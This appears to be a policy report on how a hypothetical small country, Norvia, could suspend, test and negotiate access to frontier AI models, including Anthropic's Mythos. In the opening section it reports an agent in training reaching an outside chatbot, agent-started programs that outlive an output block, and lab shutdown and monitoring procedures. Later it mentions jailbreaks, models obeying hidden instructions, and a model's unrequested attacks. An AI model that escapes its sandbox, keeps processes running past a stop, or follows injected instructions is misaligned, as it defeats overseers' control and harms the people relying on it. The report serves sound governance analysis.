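According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends OpenAI's Control Room the ID of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default.

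The 35-second limit runs only from the point when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a case from 20 September in which an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster shutdown mechanism would have shortened only the part of that delay that came after the decision to stop.

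OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a slower procedure in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour before staff paused it. The blogger Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic, which would save time but also stop more harmless jobs by mistake.

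Blocking a model's output doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has started a program on another computer, that program can keep running after the block. Blocking output also doesn't stop every kind of training. Reinforcement learning would soon halt because it requires the model to produce answers, but training on existing text doesn't require this and could continue.

Stopping training is easier in one respect, because no hospital depends on an unfinished model. The company can save the weights and resume later. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, without withdrawing a product. But Norvia would rarely know that a foreign training job was dangerous, and could do little except ask the company or its home government to stop it.

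A public service may run in many data centres and on several companies' clouds, so stopping it takes more coordination. OpenAI said little about this in 凤凰网 except that its public services have a more centralised design and their own tools for taking models down. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, so Norvia shouldn't assume OpenAI could remove a public model as quickly.

### Copies that nobody can recall

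Once people have copied an open-weight model to their own machines, the developer can't stop them from using it by closing an account or cutting a connection. These users can also fine-tune, compress or rename the model. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, argues that an off switch requires a central point of control, which such models don't have.

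Norvia can still make the model harder to get. It can ask download sites to remove the files and search for exact copies by their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so the search won't find altered copies. Removal mostly affects people who haven't downloaded the model yet, including security researchers who might have used it for defence.

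Imposing duties on companies that host models could achieve more. The two-trillion-weight model in Norvia's budget needs about 24 specialised chips, so most people who want to use it will rent access. Norvia could forbid local companies to offer the model as a service, and use model equality testing to look for renamed copies. A customer who rents only the chips and loads the weights privately would be much harder to find, and a smaller model might run on a home computer.

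Norvia would have to put most of its effort into defence. If the model is good at exploiting a particular flaw, hospitals should repair that flaw first and watch their networks for the methods seen in tests. If it helps with biology, companies that make DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures also work against other models with the same ability.

### Keeping a hospital network and a bank running

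Companies usually get time to replace a model before it is withdrawn. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave customers 11 days' notice and named a replacement. Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5* page promised that the model wouldn't be retired before June 2027, but the government's order ended access three days after launch.

Suppose Norvia orders a provider to suspend a hosted model because criminals are using a jailbreak to attack hospitals. One hospital network uses the model to sort 4,000 referrals a day. A bank uses it to answer customers' questions and write software. The provider agrees to cooperate.

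| Time | Authority and provider | Hospital network | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any emergency** | The authority lists essential services and their emergency contacts. | Staff test an older version on 1,000 past referrals. | Staff list every product that uses the model. |
| **Monday, 08:00** | The authority sends the order to the provider and a confidential notice to essential services. | New referrals go to the older version. | Customer chat moves to the older version, and staff stop the coding agents. |
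| **Monday, 10:00** | The provider closes the model to Norvian accounts. | One exempt account finishes referrals already in progress. | A fraud-alert product that the bank forgot to list stops working, so staff return to its predecessor. |
| **Monday, 10:15** | The evaluation body starts checking compliance. | Staff watch for missed urgent cases. | The security team asks for an exemption. |
| **Tuesday, 10:00** | The authority reviews the exemptions. | The exempt account closes. | Four named staff get access for defensive work. |
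| **Thursday, 08:00** | The order lapses unless a judge has approved an extension. | The older version stays in use if the order continues. | The older systems stay in use if the order continues. |

The two hours' notice is a compromise. A longer warning would help the hospitals, but if it leaked, criminals could use the extra time. The notice should give every name customers might use to reach the model, the exact time of suspension, the recommended replacement and a telephone number for requesting exemptions. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check aliases and routing rules, since a system may call a suspended model under another name.

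The older version isn't a perfect substitute. Suppose the current model missed two of the 100 urgent cases in the test and the older version missed six. To catch missed cases, staff could read the 1,000 referrals a day that the older version marks as routine in high-risk fields such as cancer. At three minutes each, this would take 50 hours a day, or a little over six full-time staff. Reading all 4,000 daily referrals would take 25 staff. Greenberg Traurig also warns that a replacement may need its own checks for data handling, customer promises and industry rules, so the hospital and bank should do these checks before an emergency.

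The software company Cosmic reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, its account of the June suspension, that it moved every customer's agents to Opus 4.8 automatically and without downtime. The State of AI describes sessions that failed elsewhere. Redirecting a new request is easier than rescuing an agent halfway through a long task, which is why the hospital's exempt account is useful.

That account should work only from the hospital's own network, have its tools switched off and expire after 24 hours. The risk is low, because the criminals use other accounts. The bank's security team needs the model's hacking skills to look for weaknesses, so the team's exemption is riskier and should cover only named people whose work the provider logs. The bank's chatbot doesn't need an exemption, because the older version can do the job.

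If the provider refused to cooperate, Norvia could send the same notice to hospitals, banks, cloud hosts and internet providers. That would control most legitimate use, but many criminals could still use the model.

### Checking compliance and restoring the model

The evaluation body can copy Willison's method and send short requests every minute. It should use accounts at the developer, each cloud host and the main resellers, and try known aliases and foreign connections. As in the safety tests, 300 refused requests wouldn't rule out the possibility that about 1% of requests get through. If the body saved enough of the suspended model's answers beforehand, it can use model equality testing to check whether a supposed older version is really the suspended model.

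Outside tests can't detect a private service run for one large customer, so the authority should ask the provider for the time of each change and the number of tokens it served to Norvian accounts afterwards. It can compare these figures with records from the hospitals and the bank, which should note when they stopped using the model and what replaced it. An inspector could check a sample on site.

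The order should also specify the conditions for restoring access to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Secretary said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. Testers could not derive a pass mark from that statement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a better method, used for a model the company had paused internally. Staff created new tests from the failures they had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

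Suppose the provider offers Norvia a new filter a week after the suspension. The testers could run the original jailbreak 300 times, then spend two days looking for variations. They should also send several hundred ordinary requests from hospitals and banks to measure how much useful work the filter blocks. If the results are good, the authority could restore access for hospitals first, other businesses a few days later, then the public, and restore agent tools last. If a variation still works but takes much longer to find, the authority might restore the model with a low rate limit while the provider improves the filter.

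The hospitals should repeat their test on past referrals before switching back, because the model would have a new filter. Some systems also won't switch back by themselves. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until somebody chose Fable 5 again.

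## Negotiating with developers and their home governments

Even with the legal power to suspend a model, Norvia will have to negotiate with a foreign developer for much of what it wants, such as early access, quick repairs and a promise of continued service. The developer's home government can then forbid the company to keep its promises. A good evaluation body should help Norvia negotiate with the company, but it will probably help much less with the home government.

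### How testing changes a negotiation

A developer knows far more about its model than its customers do. Suppose a company tells Norvia that a new filter stops the hospital jailbreak. If Norvia can't check, it must either trust the company or ignore the claim, and an honest company gets no credit for a good filter. Having its own testers try the jailbreak would solve much of this problem.

Independent tests also make a threat to restrict the model more believable. A minister who has no evidence and no replacement for the model is probably bluffing, and the company knows it. If testers have reproduced the jailbreak and checked that an older model can sort referrals safely, the minister could restrict the model with tolerable disruption, so the company may give way before the minister has to act.

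Testers can also help the company by finding flaws before criminals do, as AISI did for OpenAI. A trusted assessment is also valuable to a company whose own claims about its model might be taken for advertising.

Finally, a buyer that runs the same tests on several models can tell whether a cheaper or more cooperative supplier is good enough.

### A bargaining example

Suppose the best hosted model is worth $100 million a year to Norvia's public services, and costs the developer $20 million a year to serve to them. Norvia's fallback is an open-weight model worth $50 million a year after running costs. But nobody in Norvia has tested it, and there is a one in five chance that it has a flaw, such as obeying instructions hidden in letters, that would cause $150 million of damage. The expected damage is $30 million, so the untested fallback is worth only $20 million.

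If Norvia's testers caught two thirds of such flaws in time for the hospitals to fix them cheaply, expected damage would fall to $10 million and the fallback would be worth $40 million.

The gain from a deal is the model's value minus both the cost of serving it and the value of the fallback. The table is based on an equal split of this gain between the two sides, a common starting point in bargaining theory.

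| | Untested fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of Norvia's fallback** | $20m | $40m |
| **Gain from a deal** | $60m | $40m |
| **Price Norvia pays** | $50m | $40m |
| **Norvia's benefit after paying** | $50m | $60m |
| **Developer's profit** | $30m | $20m |

Norvia gains $10 million without ever using the fallback. It could instead keep paying $50 million and ask for early access and engineers' time worth $10 million. This gain would cover the 15-person team and rented chips in Norvia's budget, which together cost about $8 million, but not the full body, which costs $27.4 million. The full body has to be justified mainly by the harm it prevents.

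An equal split assumes more bargaining power than a small country is likely to have. If the developer could take 90% of the gain, testing the fallback would raise Norvia's benefit from $26 million to $44 million. This is a larger improvement than under an equal split, because a country with little bargaining power gets little more than its fallback. The developer might also refuse to negotiate and charge every buyer the same price. At $70 million, Norvia would buy the model if its fallback were untested, but would do better to decline if the fallback were tested.

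All of this depends on the second-best model being nearly good enough, which it may be for sorting referrals. A country is in a worse position if it wants to find the flaws in its networks before criminals with the best model do, because even a well-tested substitute may miss some of them.

### Who got access to Mythos

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models is therefore a hard test of the argument. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially gave it to about 50 partners, most of them American.

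| | Access to a Mythos model | Testing skill | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Mythos Preview in April | Comparable cyber tests since 2023 | Close US ally |
| **Japan** | Mythos Preview in early June | No visible role in the talks | US ally; large banks |
| **South Korea** | Three companies, reported in June | No visible role in the talks | US ally; memory chips |
| **India** | Reported in June; still no Mythos 5 in early July | In-house tests of critical code | Large market for Anthropic |
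| **EU** | Offered in June; Mythos 5 in September | Small teams | Very large market; enforcement powers from August |

Britain is the best example of the value of testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos. It could compare the model with older ones because it had run the same tests since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a clear advance on earlier models, which helped Anthropic answer suspicions of a publicity stunt. By May AISI was testing a newer version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

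Japan seems to have got access to Anthropic's Mythos model mainly as an ally. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told her on 12 May about plans to give Japan's government and companies access within two weeks (Jiji Press, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cites a Japanese newspaper's report that Bessent probably told the country's three largest banks at about the same time. If a US cabinet member delivered the news, the decision was presumably not Anthropic's alone.

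Japan gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in early June. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) quotes the digital minister welcoming "expanded access for like-minded nations". OpenAI had signalled that it would supply Japan with a rival model, so Anthropic risked losing a customer if it waited.

Japan was part of a wider expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get Mythos Preview once they met the company's security requirements. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times list of countries that includes Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India and South Korea. TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*, also citing the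 Financial Times, names the South Korean recipients as Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

These organisations received the model mostly to repair their own software, rather than to evaluate it for a government. Anthropic chose partners for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Norvia has eight million people, so few of its organisations would qualify, however good its testers were.

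India had a large market to offer, Anthropic's second-largest by consumption according to industry estimates cited in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). But Anthropic left India off the first list for Mythos access, and the government raised this with both the company and Washington, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). India also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models in India (Outlook Business, *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*). Days after the first reports that India would get Mythos, the June order cut off access to Mythos 5. In early July, Indians could use Fable 5 again, but Mythos 5 was still available only to Glasswing's original participants.

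The EU waited longest for a working account. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks relied on and no European institution could see the findings. Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for the model. Anthropic then offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU first had to set up security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

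The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*).

### What seems to have mattered

Five cases are too few to separate these influences properly, especially since Britain had both testing skill and a close alliance with the United States. Japan's case suggests that an ally can get access without a well-known evaluation body, and India's that a large market isn't enough to get it.

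The EU's case is harder to interpret. RUSI reports a reluctance to deal with a regulator, which may have contributed to Anthropic's delay, since the company made its offer to ENISA, which can't fine it under the AI Act. But OpenAI dealt with the same regulator and moved much faster. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission got access to a new model in the spring, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Regulatory status therefore can't explain the whole delay. Anthropic may have been more worried about security, or OpenAI may have seen a chance to please European officials while its competitor was refusing them.

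The Commission had warned in the spring that it would, if necessary, secure access to Mythos once its enforcement powers began. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they did. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission hasn't said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the powers began, and the American export order then interrupted the process.

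The clearest comparison is between Britain in April and in September, when AISI was at least as skilled but did not get access to new models, first by Anthropic's choice and then at the White House's request. Testing skill probably helps a country get access when the developer is free to choose, but it did not get Britain access when the developer or its government had other priorities.

### How governments responded to the June cut-off

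The June order affected US allies even though it wasn't aimed at them. In *The Moonshot* (2026), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, better bargaining by allies would not have prevented the order, because the government wasn't bargaining with them.

Some organisations, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concludes that the export rule, rather than merit, decided who kept access. She lists ENISA among those cut off, but an ENISA official had said earlier in June that the agency had no active access, so it may have lost only an offer of access.

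European leaders met President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive and other AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, soon after the cut-off. According to RUSI, they didn't discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The main news was that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in models. That standard would affect other countries, but they had no announced part in writing it.

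India asked for something more specific, a guarantee against abrupt cut-offs, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. US officials assured it of continued access (OECD, *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies*, 2026). Such an assurance is easy to give, and India would have no obvious remedy if the US broke it. Lawyers and consultants quoted by Gupta wanted published rules for allies instead of case-by-case favours.

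The Indian government also improved its fallback. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said the ministry had begun testing critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". This is close to the mechanism in the bargaining example. Nobody has explained how the ministry calculated the 60-70% figure. If it means that the models find about two thirds of the flaws Mythos does, an attacker with Mythos could still exploit the remaining third. Publishing a comparison of the models and Mythos on the same code would make the fallback more convincing to Indian banks and Anthropic.

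Indian companies were considering open-weight Chinese models too. Any that switched would be slow to return, because they would have to test and certify their systems again. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to argue in Washington against the next cut-off.

Many governments took the order as a reason to build models at home. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held five days after the order. It describes the main international reaction as fear of an American "kill switch" rather than concern about what the models could do. That fear may make safety testing harder to fund, because testing looks less urgent than building a replacement for American models.

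Some plans for national models predated the cut-off. The EU had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced what it called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and aims to produce a model around 2028 that combines text, images and other data. It will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will depend on the United States for hardware. The EU's first large AI computing centres won't open until about mid-2028. None of these projects would help much if the US government suspended another model next month.

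### Strategies for countries without a frontier developer

Countries can try to make a cut-off less likely, less harmful or both. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends national agreements with developers that combine data-centre projects with guaranteed access. He distinguishes the risks of overcharging, restricted supply and a complete cut-off. Competition between suppliers keeps prices down, and a spread of data centres, including some at home, reduces the risk of shortages. He suggests guarding against a cut-off with secure national facilities and a second-best developer that allies jointly keep in business.

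A country that hosts a developer's data centres could ask for test access and for every model sold in the United States to be sold there too. Anthropic's agreement with Australia already mentions possible investment in data centres and energy (Anthropic). A data centre in Norvia wouldn't have prevented the June cut-off, because the order covered foreigners everywhere, but the risk to an expensive building would have given the company a strong reason to lobby for an exemption. Norvia's testers could check that the centre served the promised model and not a weaker version.

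Chatham House considers alignment with one superpower the most coherent choice for many countries. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. Alignment is quick and gives access to the best technology, but it leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower's priorities change, as close American allies found in June. Chatham House therefore recommends written conditions for suspending access, and enough technical skill at home to evaluate the partner's systems. Publishing a bad result could still be politically difficult.

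Brookings prefers joint procurement, in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would commit a fixed share of spending in areas such as critical infrastructure and robotics, and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. The main aim is to build up the participants' own industrial AI, but the same contracts could require safety tests. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a test that every supplier must pass would be easier to defend than a preference for local ones.

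The commitment has to be binding. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had firm orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a serious competitor to the American companies.

Pooled evaluation is much cheaper and would be easier to start. Five countries of Norvia's size have 40 million people between them, and a developer would deal with one group of testers instead of five. Pooling would strengthen the countries' position only if they agreed in advance which results would make all of them refuse a model. Otherwise the developer could offer one member early access in return for approving the model.

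Building a frontier model offers the most independence but costs by far the most. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates roughly $500 billion over four years, including about three million advanced chips. He suggests starting a coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The cost would be about $240 a year for each person in the coalition, some 70 times what Norvia would spend per person on testing. Washington could try to buy off coalition members or block its chip supply. Leicht still considers access deals the best chance, but argues that a coalition would need its own model if the best systems prove decisive and the United States remains unreliable.

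Pooled evaluation and a tested open-weight fallback seem the best place for Norvia to start. Both are affordable and would still be useful if Norvia later joined one of the larger projects.

### Limits of a small country's leverage

A small country that suspends a model may mostly harm itself. In the bargaining example, the developer would lose $20 million to $30 million in profit a year, less than 0.1% of its $40 billion revenue. Norvia would lose a similar amount, but the loss would fall on its hospitals. Its threat to ban the model completely is therefore weak. Norvia could more believably threaten to switch off the model's hacking tools or move hospitals to an older version, because it could keep either measure in place for months.

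Norvia's findings could give it more leverage with a developer than its market does. If it publishes a jailbreak test that the EU can repeat, the developer has to consider what the EU might do. Norvia should give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing, and keep the working attack private.

The developer can also leave. Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing and took months to provide Mythos, but it didn't withdraw its other models from Europe. Norvia can't assume that a developer would be as patient with it. It can make staying easier by asking for the same documents as the EU does and accepting tests by trusted partners. A developer that already complies in Europe would then save little work or money by leaving Norvia.

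The home government's power is harder to limit. Brookings says Washington might respond to an independent coalition by placing conditions on chip exports and cloud contracts, or by applying pressure through security relationships. A draft State Department letter, reported in August, warned members of Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent it. The wording could cover a joint procurement scheme, but it less clearly covers a shared testing programme.

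Countries that supply chipmaking machines, memory chips or minerals could threaten to retaliate. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that such a threat may work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. A tested fallback doesn't lose its value this way. Norvia would have to install chips before a dispute began. They would keep running an open-weight model after a cut-off, but might be hard to replace when they wore out.

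An evaluation body that depends on a developer's goodwill may also soften its findings. AISI's published work is some evidence against this. Its report on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, for example, was unflattering to OpenAI. But outsiders can't see results that AISI chose not to publish, or questions it decided not to ask. In the case of Mythos Preview, the developer might even have benefited from an alarming verdict, so readers can't assume that biased testers would err towards reassurance.

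Norvia could reduce the pressure by having its foreign ministry negotiate and letting the testers decide what to publish. For every major model, the testers could also publish when they asked for access, when they got it and what level of access they received. Developers would then know that a refusal would become public, and the testers would have less reason to hide disagreements to keep their access.
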